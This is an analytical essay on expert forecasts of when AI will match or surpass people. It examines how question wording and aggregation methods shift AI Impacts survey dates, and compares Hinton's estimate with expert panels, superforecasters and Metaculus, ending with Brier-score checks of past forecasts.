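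The organisers of the 2024 round also think that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the companies building the most advanced AI, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues from which the survey draws its names. Someone who has spent two years on unpublished work at OpenAI or Anthropic would not be invited. Including more of these researchers might produce a date before 2042, since they see new systems months before anyone else and their employers' leaders tend to give very early dates. The 2023 data lend this little support, because people in industry did not give significantly different dates from people in universities. But "industry" covers thousands of companies, and the survey may have included too few people from those building the most advanced AI for a difference to show.

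## Why do the answers change with the wording and the method of combination?

In December 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098. Portfolio notes that those dates are 56 years apart, about three times the 18-year wait for HLMI. The gap must come from the questions rather than from differences between the people who answered them. Grace points out in *FAQ*, her account of the survey's methods, that AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so each group is an unbiased sample of all the respondents.

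### Every task and every occupation

Every job is made up of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, reads scans, operates and decides what to do when an operation goes wrong. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) could therefore do every job (FAOL). FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, and perhaps earlier, because many tasks aren't part of anyone's job. Anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 should give FAOL at least 50% by then, if both forecasts are based on the same assumptions about the world.

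The answers are even stranger because FAOL is, in one respect, easier to satisfy than HLMI. HLMI requires that machines "can accomplish" every task, while FAOL requires only that machines "could be built" to do each occupation. Respondents still expect FAOL decades later.

The gap was more than a century in 2022 and has narrowed since then only because the waits for both FAOL and HLMI have become shorter. The wait for FAOL was 2.7 times as long as the wait for HLMI in 2016, 3.8 times in 2022 and about 4 times in 2024, so the two forecasts are not converging.

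Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that people answer differently when the same question is worded differently. Alternatively, respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than they are. The word "task" might suggest something short and self-contained, such as translating a page, while "occupation" might suggest years of dealing with colleagues, customers and surprises. This would be a misreading, though an easy one to make, because dealing with surprises also counts as a task under the HLMI definition.

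Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues undisrupted, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 for the chance of each milestone within twenty years, the median answer was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. If a major disruption would make either milestone impossible in that period, respondents would have to put the chance of one at 93% for the assumption to explain the whole gap. The average answers, 35% and 12%, would still imply a chance of about 65%. Few researchers are likely to be that pessimistic about the next twenty years.

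The order of the questions may matter more. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also name an occupation they expect to be among the last to become automatable and estimate when that will happen. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. People who get the HLMI question have no such prompt, so they may overlook the hardest tasks and give too early a date. Either group's answers could be the distorted ones.

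Some respondents may also have misread FAOL as requiring economic deployment, as Sarma and colleagues did. Respondents had only a quarter of an hour for the whole survey, so they could misread a definition that researchers writing a report on forecasting also got wrong. Adoption often takes decades, so even a modest number of such misreadings would make the group's date later.

These explanations could all be partly right. The survey cannot separate them, because the FAOL and HLMI questions differ in their wording, their assumptions and the questions that precede them. To measure the effect of each difference, AI Impacts would have to vary them one at a time, for instance by giving half the FAOL group the instruction about disruption. It would also help to ask the same people both questions, show them their two answers and ask which one they wanted to change. Without such tests, nobody knows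 whether 2042 or 2098 is closer to what researchers believe.

Readers usually see only the earlier date. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 answers that AI Impacts published, Adamczewski (2024) checked 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that most people who have heard of the survey do not know that it produced a second date.

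### "How many years?" or "how likely?"

The form of the question also affects the answers. AI Impacts randomly assigns half of its respondents to give the number of years until an event reaches a fixed probability, and the other half to give the probability that it happens within a fixed period. Each person keeps the same form throughout. People with settled beliefs should describe the same curve of probability over time either way.

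People who give probabilities for fixed periods produce much later forecasts than people who give numbers of years. In 2023, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, in 2040, for respondents who gave numbers of years, and after 34 years, in 2057, for those who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 comes from averaging both groups. Grace and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

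The difference appears in the raw answers, before any curve fitting or averaging. Adamczewski reports that the median respondent who gave years put a 10% chance of HLMI 5 years ahead and a 50% chance 20 years ahead. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median was 10% within 10 years and 50% within 40, twice as long in both cases.

Answers about single occupations show the same pattern. Respondents asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. But among those asked for the year in which that chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

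One possible reason is that asking for a number of years implies that HLMI will eventually arrive. Respondents can write "never", but few people answer a question about years that way. Doubters who are asked for the chance of HLMI within ten years can write 0%, and at least 15% of the people asked that question did. This is a guess, and it would not explain why answers also differed so much among people who gave HLMI a substantial chance.

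The effect may also help explain why Hinton's range of "5 to 20 years" in May 2023 sounded more confident than the probability of one half he gave nine months later. His view may have changed little, and his second forecast may have been later because he stated it as a probability for a fixed period, though one person's remarks are not enough to establish this.

This problem affects comparisons between survey rounds less, because AI Impacts has kept both forms. Even the more cautious group's 34-year wait in 2023 was shorter than the combined wait of 37 years in 2022. Researchers' forecasts therefore moved earlier between those rounds, whichever form is used. The survey is better evidence for that change than for any particular year.

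Wording has had far larger effects elsewhere. Karger and colleagues, in *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), asked members of the public with college degrees for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Some of them first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the others'. Grace doubts that AI researchers, who are used to numbers, would change their answers so much, and notes that the lower answers are not necessarily better. But she lists inconsistency between wordings among the survey's significant limitations, and Grace and colleagues treat it as evidence that even the researchers' combined answers may be inaccurate.

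### The choice of curve

AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each respondent's three points, but the curve usually misses at least one of them, and Adamczewski found that some of the misses were very large. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of being reached within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which reduced the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to one in 5,000.

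The fitting method causes many of these errors. It minimises the squared difference between the stated and fitted probabilities, so a miss of five percentage points counts the same near 99% as near 50%. But moving from 94% to 99% cuts the chance that the event will take longer from 6% to 1%, which is a much bigger change of opinion than moving from 50% to 55%. Adamczewski tried log loss instead, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. He also tried other standard curves and flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points.

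None of these changes made much difference to the group's forecast. By his informal estimate, the original method fitted more than 15% of the answers extremely badly, but most of the curves were acceptable and the bad ones did not shift the average much. Doubts about the gamma curve are therefore little reason to distrust the date of 2047, though the choice of curve would matter to anyone who wanted to know what a particular respondent believed.

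### Averaging probabilities or taking the middle forecaster

The next choice is how to combine the curves. Suppose three forecasters, writing at the start of 2025, give median years of 2030, 2045 and 2100, which are 5, 20 and 75 years away. Suppose also that each thinks the yearly chance of a breakthrough stays constant until it happens. A forecaster whose median is m years away then gives a probability of 1 − 2^(−t/m) that it will happen within t years.

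One way to combine the three forecasters' answers is to average their probabilities for each year, as AI Impacts does. By the start of 2045, the probabilities are 94%, 50% and 17%, which average 54%. The average passes 50% in 2042, so the median year is 2042. Taking the middle forecaster's probability for each year instead gives a median year of 2045, and averaging the three forecasters' median years gives 2058.

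| Chance that it has happened | Averaging the probabilities | Taking the middle forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2029 | 2031 |
| 50% | 2042 | 2045 |
| 80% | 2096 | 2071 |

The two methods in the table differ by three years at 50%, but by 25 years at 80%. Averaging gives a more spread-out forecast because it includes the disagreement between the forecasters, while the middle forecaster's curve shows only that person's uncertainty.

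The methods also differ in how much the result changes when one forecaster revises an answer. If the most optimistic forecaster moved from 2030 to 2044, the middle forecaster's median year would still be 2045, but the average probability would reach 50% in 2053 instead of 2042. Using the middle forecaster's year protects the result from one eccentric answer, but it can also leave the result unchanged after a large and well-founded change of opinion.

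These results depend on the assumed curves. Suppose instead that each forecaster is confident of the date to within a few years, with a bell curve centred on their median year and a standard deviation of two years. Both methods then reach 50% in 2045, but they reach 80% more than half a century apart. The middle forecaster reaches 80% in 2046, while the average doesn't reach it until 2099, when the third forecaster's probability has risen enough.

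Adamczewski found a similar pattern in the survey's curves, with the median giving lower probabilities than the average for early years and higher ones for late years. The difference is greatest for FAOL, because opinion on it is so divided. For 2080 and 2100, many respondents give probabilities close to zero and many others close to 100%, with fewer in between. The average of such answers may match almost nobody's view, but the median depends heavily on the few people in the middle.

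He also considered averaging the years themselves, but a few extreme answers would dominate the result. The average answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. Since "never" counts as 100 million years, one "never" in about 130 replies is enough to produce that average.

Some forecasting researchers prefer to combine forecasts by taking the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not. They multiply the odds from n forecasters together and take the nth root. This method gives more weight to confident forecasts, those near 0% or 100%. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%. If the second forecaster says 0.1% instead, the average falls only slightly, to 5.05%, but the geometric mean falls to about 1%.

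Adamczewski could not use this method for his main result. Many respondents' curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and one such curve can force the group's answer to 0% or 100%. Limiting the extreme values avoids the problem, but the result then depends on where the analyst sets the limit. He found that the geometric mean roughly matches the ordinary average if every probability below 10% counts as 10% and every one above 90% counts as 90%. He thought this was an odd way to treat the answers, because half the respondents had been told to give dates for exactly those two probabilities.

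He chose the median, largely because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or years. He had "very low" confidence that it improves on the average, and he considers averaging reasonable too. Neither method is simply a mistake, so the difference between their results is part of the uncertainty.

### Pooling the two questions

Adamczewski changed the headline date most by treating HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question and combining the answers. More than twice as many people had answered the HLMI question, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight. Without the resampling, the combined date would have been earlier.

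| Answers used | Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma curves, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma curves, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, with equal weight | Flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL date of 2110 is his recalculation with the original method. The journal article gives 2116, and he does not explain the difference.

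Pooling moves the median year from 2047 to 2073. His other changes contribute little to this shift, since applying them to each question separately gives median years very close to the published ones. The 80% date of 2103 is earlier than the 80% date for either question alone, which pooling cannot explain. This comes from using the median, which prevents people who expect automation to take many centuries from pushing the end of the curve later.

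His main argument for pooling is that most people will remember only one date, and if the organisers publish two, readers can pick the one that suits them. He also notes that Grace and colleagues already combine the two forms of each question, although the answers differ by a factor of two, so anyone who objects to mixing different wordings should also object to the date of 2047.

The argument against pooling is that only the HLMI dates are conditional on undisrupted science, so it is unclear what conditions apply to the pooled date of 2073. If respondents had two different events in mind, 2073 is a forecast of neither. Pooling makes most sense if the gap is purely a framing effect, but the survey cannot settle whether it is. Adamczewski has only "moderate" confidence in the choice to pool.

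He is much more confident that analysts should show how far respondents disagree. In his pooled results, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the answers ran from 25% to 100%. Some of this spread comes from the different wordings, so respondents would disagree less if they all answered the same question. He therefore recommends giving two points on the curve, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, instead of a single median year.

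### The interval around a headline year

The 2023 answers give a median year of 2040, 2047, 2057, 2073 or 2116, depending on the question and how the answers are combined. For HLMI alone, the medians span 17 years, from 2040 to 2057, depending on whether respondents gave years or probabilities. Including FAOL widens the range to 76 years. All these dates come from one survey that was open for less than three weeks, so new evidence about AI cannot explain the differences.

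The same effects presumably apply to the December 2024 date of 2042. If the two forms of the HLMI question differed by the same proportion as in 2023, they would give about 2037 and 2050. So even for someone who is sure that HLMI is the right question, the date could be about five years earlier or eight years later. If the FAOL answers are just as good a guide to what researchers believe, the range extends to at least 2098 and is about sixty years wide.

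## How does one half within twenty years compare with surveys and forecasting panels?

Hinton gave a probability for a fixed deadline, whereas most surveys report the year in which a group's probability reaches 50%. Comparing them fairly requires a single deadline, and the obvious choice is Hinton's, June 2044.

Hinton's June 2024 estimate of one half within twenty years implies a median year of 2044. AI researchers' median year for HLMI was 2047 in the October 2023 survey and 2042 in the December 2024 survey. If their opinion moved at a steady pace between the two, their median in June 2024 was also 2044. The survey data are too imprecise for this exact match to mean much, since in 2023 the answers of respondents who gave numbers of years and those who gave probabilities differed by 17 years. Hinton cannot have taken his figure from the later survey, because its results did not appear until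 September 2026.

### From a median year to a twenty-year probability

Grace and colleagues give the years in which the researchers' combined forecast reaches 10% and 50%. For every task these are 2027 and 2047, or 4 and 24 years after 2023. A Weibull curve, a standard curve for waiting times, can pass exactly through both points. Its formula is:

chance within t years = 1 − 0.5^((t/m)^k)

Here m is the wait for a 50% chance and k sets the shape. If k is 1, the chance is the same every year, and if k is larger, the yearly chance rises as time passes. With m at 24, the curve gives 10% after 4 years only if (4/24)^k is 0.152, because 0.5^0.152 is 0.9. That makes k about 1.05. The chance within twenty years follows in two steps:

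(20/24)^1.05 = 0.826

1 − 0.5^0.826 = 0.44

Researchers therefore gave HLMI about a 44% chance of arriving within twenty years of the 2023 survey. The same calculation gives about 14% for the automation of every occupation (FAOL), where the waits are 14 and 93 years and k is almost exactly 1.

Both figures are approximate because the published forecasts are averages of many gamma curves, not Weibull curves. Adamczewski recalculated them and gave the years in which they reach 20% and 80%, so readers can check where the approximation holds.

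| Point on the curve | Weibull curve | Recalculated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, 20% | 2031 | 2031 |
| Every task, 80% | 2076 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, 20% | 2053 | 2051 |
| Every occupation, 80% | 2240 | 2843 |

The Weibull curve fits the actual forecast well at 20% probability but poorly at 80%, where a minority of very late answers pushes the forecast later. Twenty years ahead falls in the early part of the curve for both questions, so the error there is probably a percentage point or two.

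In the raw answers, half of the respondents gave a probability for twenty years directly, and their average for AI doing every task was 34.7%. The other half gave numbers of years, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years, so it was probably about 54% after 20. The average of the two halves is again about 44%.

Moving the deadline from October 2043 to June 2044 raises each probability by about one point, to 45% for every task and 15% for every occupation. If the December 2024 forecast distributions had the same shapes as those of 2023, they gave about 54% for every task and 17% for every occupation by 2044. Hinton's 50% is between the 45% and 54% for every task, and about three times the 15% or 17% for every occupation.

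The HLMI figures assume that nothing seriously disrupts science, while Hinton stated no such condition. If researchers saw a 10% chance of a disruption that would rule out HLMI for the whole period, their 44% would fall to about 39%. But HLMI is harder to reach than Hinton's event, so a researcher who gave HLMI 44% should have given Hinton's event a higher probability. Hinton may therefore have been slightly more cautious than the average respondent.

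The comparison is very different if his words are given a much stronger reading, that machines will be vastly better than people at all professions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) has 282 answers on how soon this would follow HLMI. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within thirty years. A Weibull curve through those two points gives about 32% within ten years. If HLMI arrived ten years after the survey, that would be the chance of vastly superior machines by the twenty-year mark. Averaging over all the possible arrival dates for HLMI gives a chance of about 14% by then.

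This calculation is rough because it mixes average and median answers, but it suggests that researchers in 2023 thought vastly superior machines were unlikely within twenty years. Hinton made a similar distinction in his February 2024 lecture, where he allowed much longer for AI to become far smarter than people.

### Whether most experts agreed with him

In December 2024 Hinton said that most experts expected AI to become smarter than people within about twenty years. An average probability near one half does not show that most experts expect this. If six out of ten researchers give the event a 40% chance and the other four give it 65%, the average is 50%, but only four think the event more likely than not. Testing Hinton's remark requires the share of respondents whose own median year falls within the period.

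The raw 2023 survey answers, as summarised by Adamczewski, limit how large or small the share of respondents who gave HLMI at least a 50% chance within twenty years could be. Among respondents who gave numbers of years, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years and the 85th percentile was 50 years. At least half of this group, counting those who answered exactly 20, and at most about 85% therefore put the 50% point within twenty years. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance within twenty years was 30% and the 85th percentile was 75%, so at least 15% but fewer than half thought HLMI at least as likely as not in that period.

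Taking the two groups together, between a third and two thirds of respondents expected HLMI within twenty years. The share is probably close to half, but whether it was a majority cannot be determined from the percentiles. For the question about every occupation, the share was clearly below half. The median wait for a 50% chance was 70 years. Only about 15% of those who gave years answered 20 or less, and fewer than 15% of those who gave probabilities put the chance within twenty years at 50% or more.

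By the time Hinton made his remark, the researchers' combined forecast of the wait for HLMI had fallen by a quarter, from 24 years to 18. If every respondent had shortened their timeline by the same proportion, the typical respondent asked for a number of years would have said 15, well within Hinton's twenty. The typical respondent asked for a probability would have put the chance within twenty years at about 37%. Hinton's remark therefore described the first group's views fairly well but not the second's, even though researchers were randomly assigned to the two groups.

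"Smarter than people" is easier to achieve than HLMI, so Hinton is more likely to have been right about the event he had in mind. But the survey does not support the impression that experts had reached a consensus.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each round of its survey, while the Forecasting Research Institute asks the same people new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts that began work in June 2025 and includes highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The experts wrote out their reasons and spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, nearly three times as long as AI researchers typically spent on the 2023 survey.

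The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Most of the superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The others earned the title on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that deals mainly with geopolitics.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panelists' answers to questions about AGI, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same post describes a standard that would be harder to reach,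 "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks.

The panelists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. The panelists then forecast the year this would happen, assuming that it did. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Multiplying the two answers removes the assumption. The table's values for 2044 (Hinton's deadline) and 2046 (twenty years after the survey) are linear interpolations between the published points.

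| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2044 | 36% | 29% |
| 2046 | 41% | 33% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. The institute's heading gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which leaves out the condition and makes the experts' forecast look about seven years too early. The overall figures are approximate, because multiplying two median answers does not necessarily give the same result as multiplying each expert's two answers and then taking the median. They also reflect a typical expert's uncertainty, not the range of opinion across the panel. In the panel's earlier surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's uncertainty accounted for the rest.

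Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it happens, which makes the chance 40% by 2047. If their forecast rises at the same rate as the experts', the chance is about 35% by 2044 and 38% by 2046.

Superforecasters have probably shortened their timelines since 2022, but by less than the headline years suggest. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament on existential risks gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060. They gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters of 2026 reach 50% in about 2054, six years earlier than 2060. Their headline year of 2047 is 13 years earlier, but it applies only if AGI arrives this century. The definitions also differed, so even the six-year shift is uncertain.

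### Forecasting what panelists will say

Panelists forecast whether their colleagues will agree that AGI exists, which differs slightly from forecasting whether it will exist. Murphy and colleagues had used a vaguer form of this wording in 2025, when they asked whether the average panelist would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The experts gave "rapid" an average of 23%, which Murphy and colleagues reported as the chance that the world would look most like the rapid scenario.

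Those are different quantities, because a forecaster who expects rapid progress may also expect colleagues to be slow to recognise it. It is also unclear what an average panelist would say if, for example, 40% chose "rapid" and 60% chose "moderate". The 2026 question removes that ambiguity by requiring more than half of the panel to agree. There could still be a delay between the arrival of AGI and most panelists accepting that it has arrived, and judging by the argument over GPT-6 Astra, that delay could be long.

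If panelists needed two years to agree that AGI had arrived, AGI by 2044 would correspond to agreement by 2046, and the experts' figure would rise from 29% to 33%. A five-year delay would raise it to 38%. The wording therefore explains only part of the gap between the panel's figure and Hinton's one half.

The panel is much more cautious than the AI researchers, who gave HLMI about a 54% chance of arriving by 2044, and this gap is harder to explain. The panel's definition of AGI is easier to meet in several ways, since it excludes manual work, covers 90% of tasks instead of all of them and allows the system to cost more than a human worker. But it is harder to meet in other ways, because the system must be on sale and must beat very good professionals.

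The form of the question may also have pushed the panel's forecasts later. Panelists had to consider whether AGI would come this century at all, which gave doubters an obvious way to express their doubt, and a definition that mentions every occupation may have made panelists think of the jobs hardest to automate. Both effects may also have influenced the AI researchers' survey. The panel's mix of professions is a less likely explanation, because Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists.

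The panel's near-term forecasts suggest that its AGI dates are already somewhat out of date. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could succeed at the same rate on tasks that take 3.1 hours. The experts had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

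Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings from there. That would take less than six months if the time horizon doubles every four months, and less than ten months if it doubles every seven. At either pace, AI would reach the experts' 2030 milestone by early 2027.

Panelists had also begun to expect more from AI over the previous nine months. In Forecasting Research Institute surveys, 264 experts and superforecasters twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance. The average rating rose by 0.20 levels for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. Panelists would probably give earlier dates if they answered the AGI question again after the release of Astra, but changes of this size would not raise 29% to 80%.

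### Groups that expect AGI sooner

Metaculus is an online platform that publishes a combined estimate from its users' forecasts. Grace and colleagues report that its median forecast for the first general AI system moved from 2039, as of 2023, to 2031, as of January 2025. Sarma and colleagues describe a drop in the forecast time remaining from about fifty years to about five as of 2025, even for questions whose criteria include robotics.

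A median of 2031, as seen from January 2025, implies a chance of almost 90% by 2044 if the yearly chance stays constant. The true figure could be lower, because some users may think that AGI will take many decades if it does not come soon. The event also differs from the panel's. The Metaculus question resolves when a system meets listed capability thresholds, which could happen well before a system outperforms the best tenth of professionals in every office job.

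People who work on AI safety give similar dates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk research, surveyed participants, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Half of the respondents put their median year for AGI between about 2032 and 2037, and half put the year for a 25% chance between about 2028 and 2032. A Weibull curve fitted to a forecast near the middle of both ranges, with 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2034, gives roughly 86% by 2044.

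These respondents agreed with one another far more than AI researchers do. The middle half of their answers spans about five years. In Adamczewski's pooled version of the 2023 survey, the middle half spans more than 55 years, because at least a quarter of researchers had a median year before 2048 and at least a quarter had one after 2103.

The close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to make a career of preventing disasters from it, and people who expect it in 2110 are unlikely to attend such a meeting. Attendees also read one another's work and talk to one another, so their forecasts aren't independent. The survey still shows what a well-informed group with an unusual interest in the question believed early in 2026.

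The most recent survey is an online poll from October 2026, in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report, describes the results. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. This definition is much closer to Hinton's wording than HLMI or the panel's definition is.

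Of the 103 respondents, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so about two thirds thought it would exist by 2031. Only 3.9% considered it impossible. Far fewer, 5.9%, thought that superintelligence in the usual strong sense already existed. Another 20.6% expected it in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25 years.

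The respondents' views on what AGI would require are somewhat at odds with these dates. More than half (52.4%) thought it would require a fundamental breakthrough. Two thirds expected AGI within five years or believed it was already here, so at least 18% of the sample must have held both opinions. They may expect the breakthrough very soon or think that one has just happened, but some may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

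The poll deserves little weight on its own. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points on the two-thirds figure, and Playtech does not explain how Cybernews selected the researchers. Anyone who had contributed to a preprint (a paper released before peer review) could qualify, so the group may differ from the authors AI Impacts surveys. Respondents also gave best-guess dates, not probabilities, so two thirds of them naming a date before 2032 does not mean the group gave AGI a two-thirds chance by then.

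### The estimates side by side

| Who answered | When | Event | Median year | Chance by 2044 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | June 2024 | AI more intelligent than people | 2044 | 50% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | HLMI (every task) | 2047 | About 45% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | FAOL (every occupation) | 2116 | About 15% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 | About 54% |
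| AI researchers | December 2024 | FAOL | 2098 | About 17% |
| Metaculus users | January 2025 | First general AI system | 2031 | Almost 90%, if the yearly chance is constant |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AGI | 2032 to 2037 for half of them | About 86% for a typical answer |
| Expert panel | April to May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | About 2057 | About 29% |
| Superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | About 2054 | About 35% |
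| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | AGI | Three to five years ahead | Not a probability; two thirds expect it by 2031 |

Hinton's estimate of one half by 2044 was ordinary in 2024. AI researchers gave almost the same estimate for machines being able to do every task. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave a median year of 2043 for AGI, according to Grace and colleagues. Metaculus users expected AGI sooner than Hinton did, and the superforecasters of 2022 expected it later. His estimate would have seemed bold only to someone who took "more intelligent than us" to mean able to do every job, or vastly better than people at all of them.

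By late 2026, few groups still gave about one half. The expert panel and the superforecasters were at roughly 30 to 35%, while Metaculus users and AI safety leaders had gone well past 80%. Averaging the two camps would give a number not far above one half, but neither camp held that view. The researchers' 54% is still close to Hinton's figure, but it dates from December 2024.

The camps' forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. The panel's AGI has to beat top professionals in every non-physical occupation, and a majority of experts must agree that it does. Hinton's event is much less demanding, and the groups that forecast something closer to it give it much more than an even chance. One half by 2044 therefore looks too low, as of late 2026, for AI that is more intelligent than a typical person. It is still higher than the most carefully selected panel's probability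 for AI that outperforms the best people in every field.

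## Can such probabilities be checked, and how have earlier ones fared?

Hinton's deadline is June 2044, but the outcome will be almost no evidence of whether one half was a good estimate, because he gave AI the same chance of surpassing people as of failing to. The best evidence before then is how similar forecasts have turned out and whether forecasters revise them sensibly.

### Calibration and the Brier score

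Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 50% chance happen about half the time, and those they give 90% happen about nine times in ten. Checking this takes many forecasts. If someone correctly gives a 50% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, the number that happen will fall between 40 and 60 about 95% of the time. If the true frequency were 60%, a hundred forecasts would barely be enough to reveal the error. Hinton's probability for AI surpassing people is a single forecast of an event that can happen at most once, so it can't be checked this way.

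The Brier score grades an individual forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The table gives the scores for several probabilities that AI will surpass people by 2044.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
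| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 |

The outcome will give a better score to either the people who said 15% or the people who said 85%, but someone who said 50% will score 0.25 either way. Someone who said 85% and was wrong would score 0.72, but that might be bad luck, because a well-calibrated forecaster who says 85% is wrong about one time in seven.

Forecasters cannot expect to improve their Brier scores, where lower is better, by misreporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance expects to score 0.21 by saying so (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). Saying 90% would raise the expected score to 0.25, and saying 50% would score 0.25 whether or not the event happened.

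Good forecasters do much better than that. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that superforecasters averaged 0.096 on ForecastBench, a continuously updated forecasting test, and the general public averaged about 0.121. Someone who always gave about 69% to the outcome that occurred would score 0.096. These averages come from many questions with known answers, and nobody has a comparable record on AGI.

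Forecasts can also affect the outcome. Sarma and colleagues point out that predictions of early AGI attract money and talent, which may speed up development, but may also provoke regulation that slows it. They compare this with Moore's Law, an observation about the growth of computing power that chipmakers turned into a target. Hinton wants governments to slow AI development. If they do so partly because of his warnings, and AI has not surpassed people by 2044, critics might say his forecast failed even though the warnings had their intended effect.

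### Forecasts that have fallen due

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". That is close to the modern definition of full automation of labor (FAOL), and the deadline passed in 1985. Simon gave no probability, but he wrote as if he had little doubt. If he had given 95%, his Brier score would have been 0.90.

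The same year, I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. He meant a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. His forecast was much more cautious than Simon's, though writers on AI often list both as famous failures. If "more probable than not" meant 55%, Good scored 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 he would have got for saying 50%.

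GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes a 2018 survey in which 2,000 members of the American public estimated when machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent gave this a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Combining the answers by the method AI Impacts had used for researchers in 2016 gave a 50% chance by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers.

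By late 2026, machines had probably not met this definition, which includes manual work. That does not refute the public's forecast, which put half the probability on later years. The outcome in 2028 will not settle much either, because a forecast of 54% will get a Brier score of 0.21 if machines meet the definition by then and 0.29 if they do not.

It is also unclear whether the researchers' date was better. By December 2024 their median year for HLMI had moved from 2061 to 2042, slightly more than halfway to the public's 2026. The public was asked about something easier to achieve, though. GovAI doubted that this difference in definition explained the gap, partly because an earlier pilot survey had produced similarly early dates. But the pilot asked about machines with the intelligence of an average human being, which is also much easier to achieve than doing every task better than people.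 Respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave slightly later dates than everyone else, but their dates were still much earlier than the researchers'.

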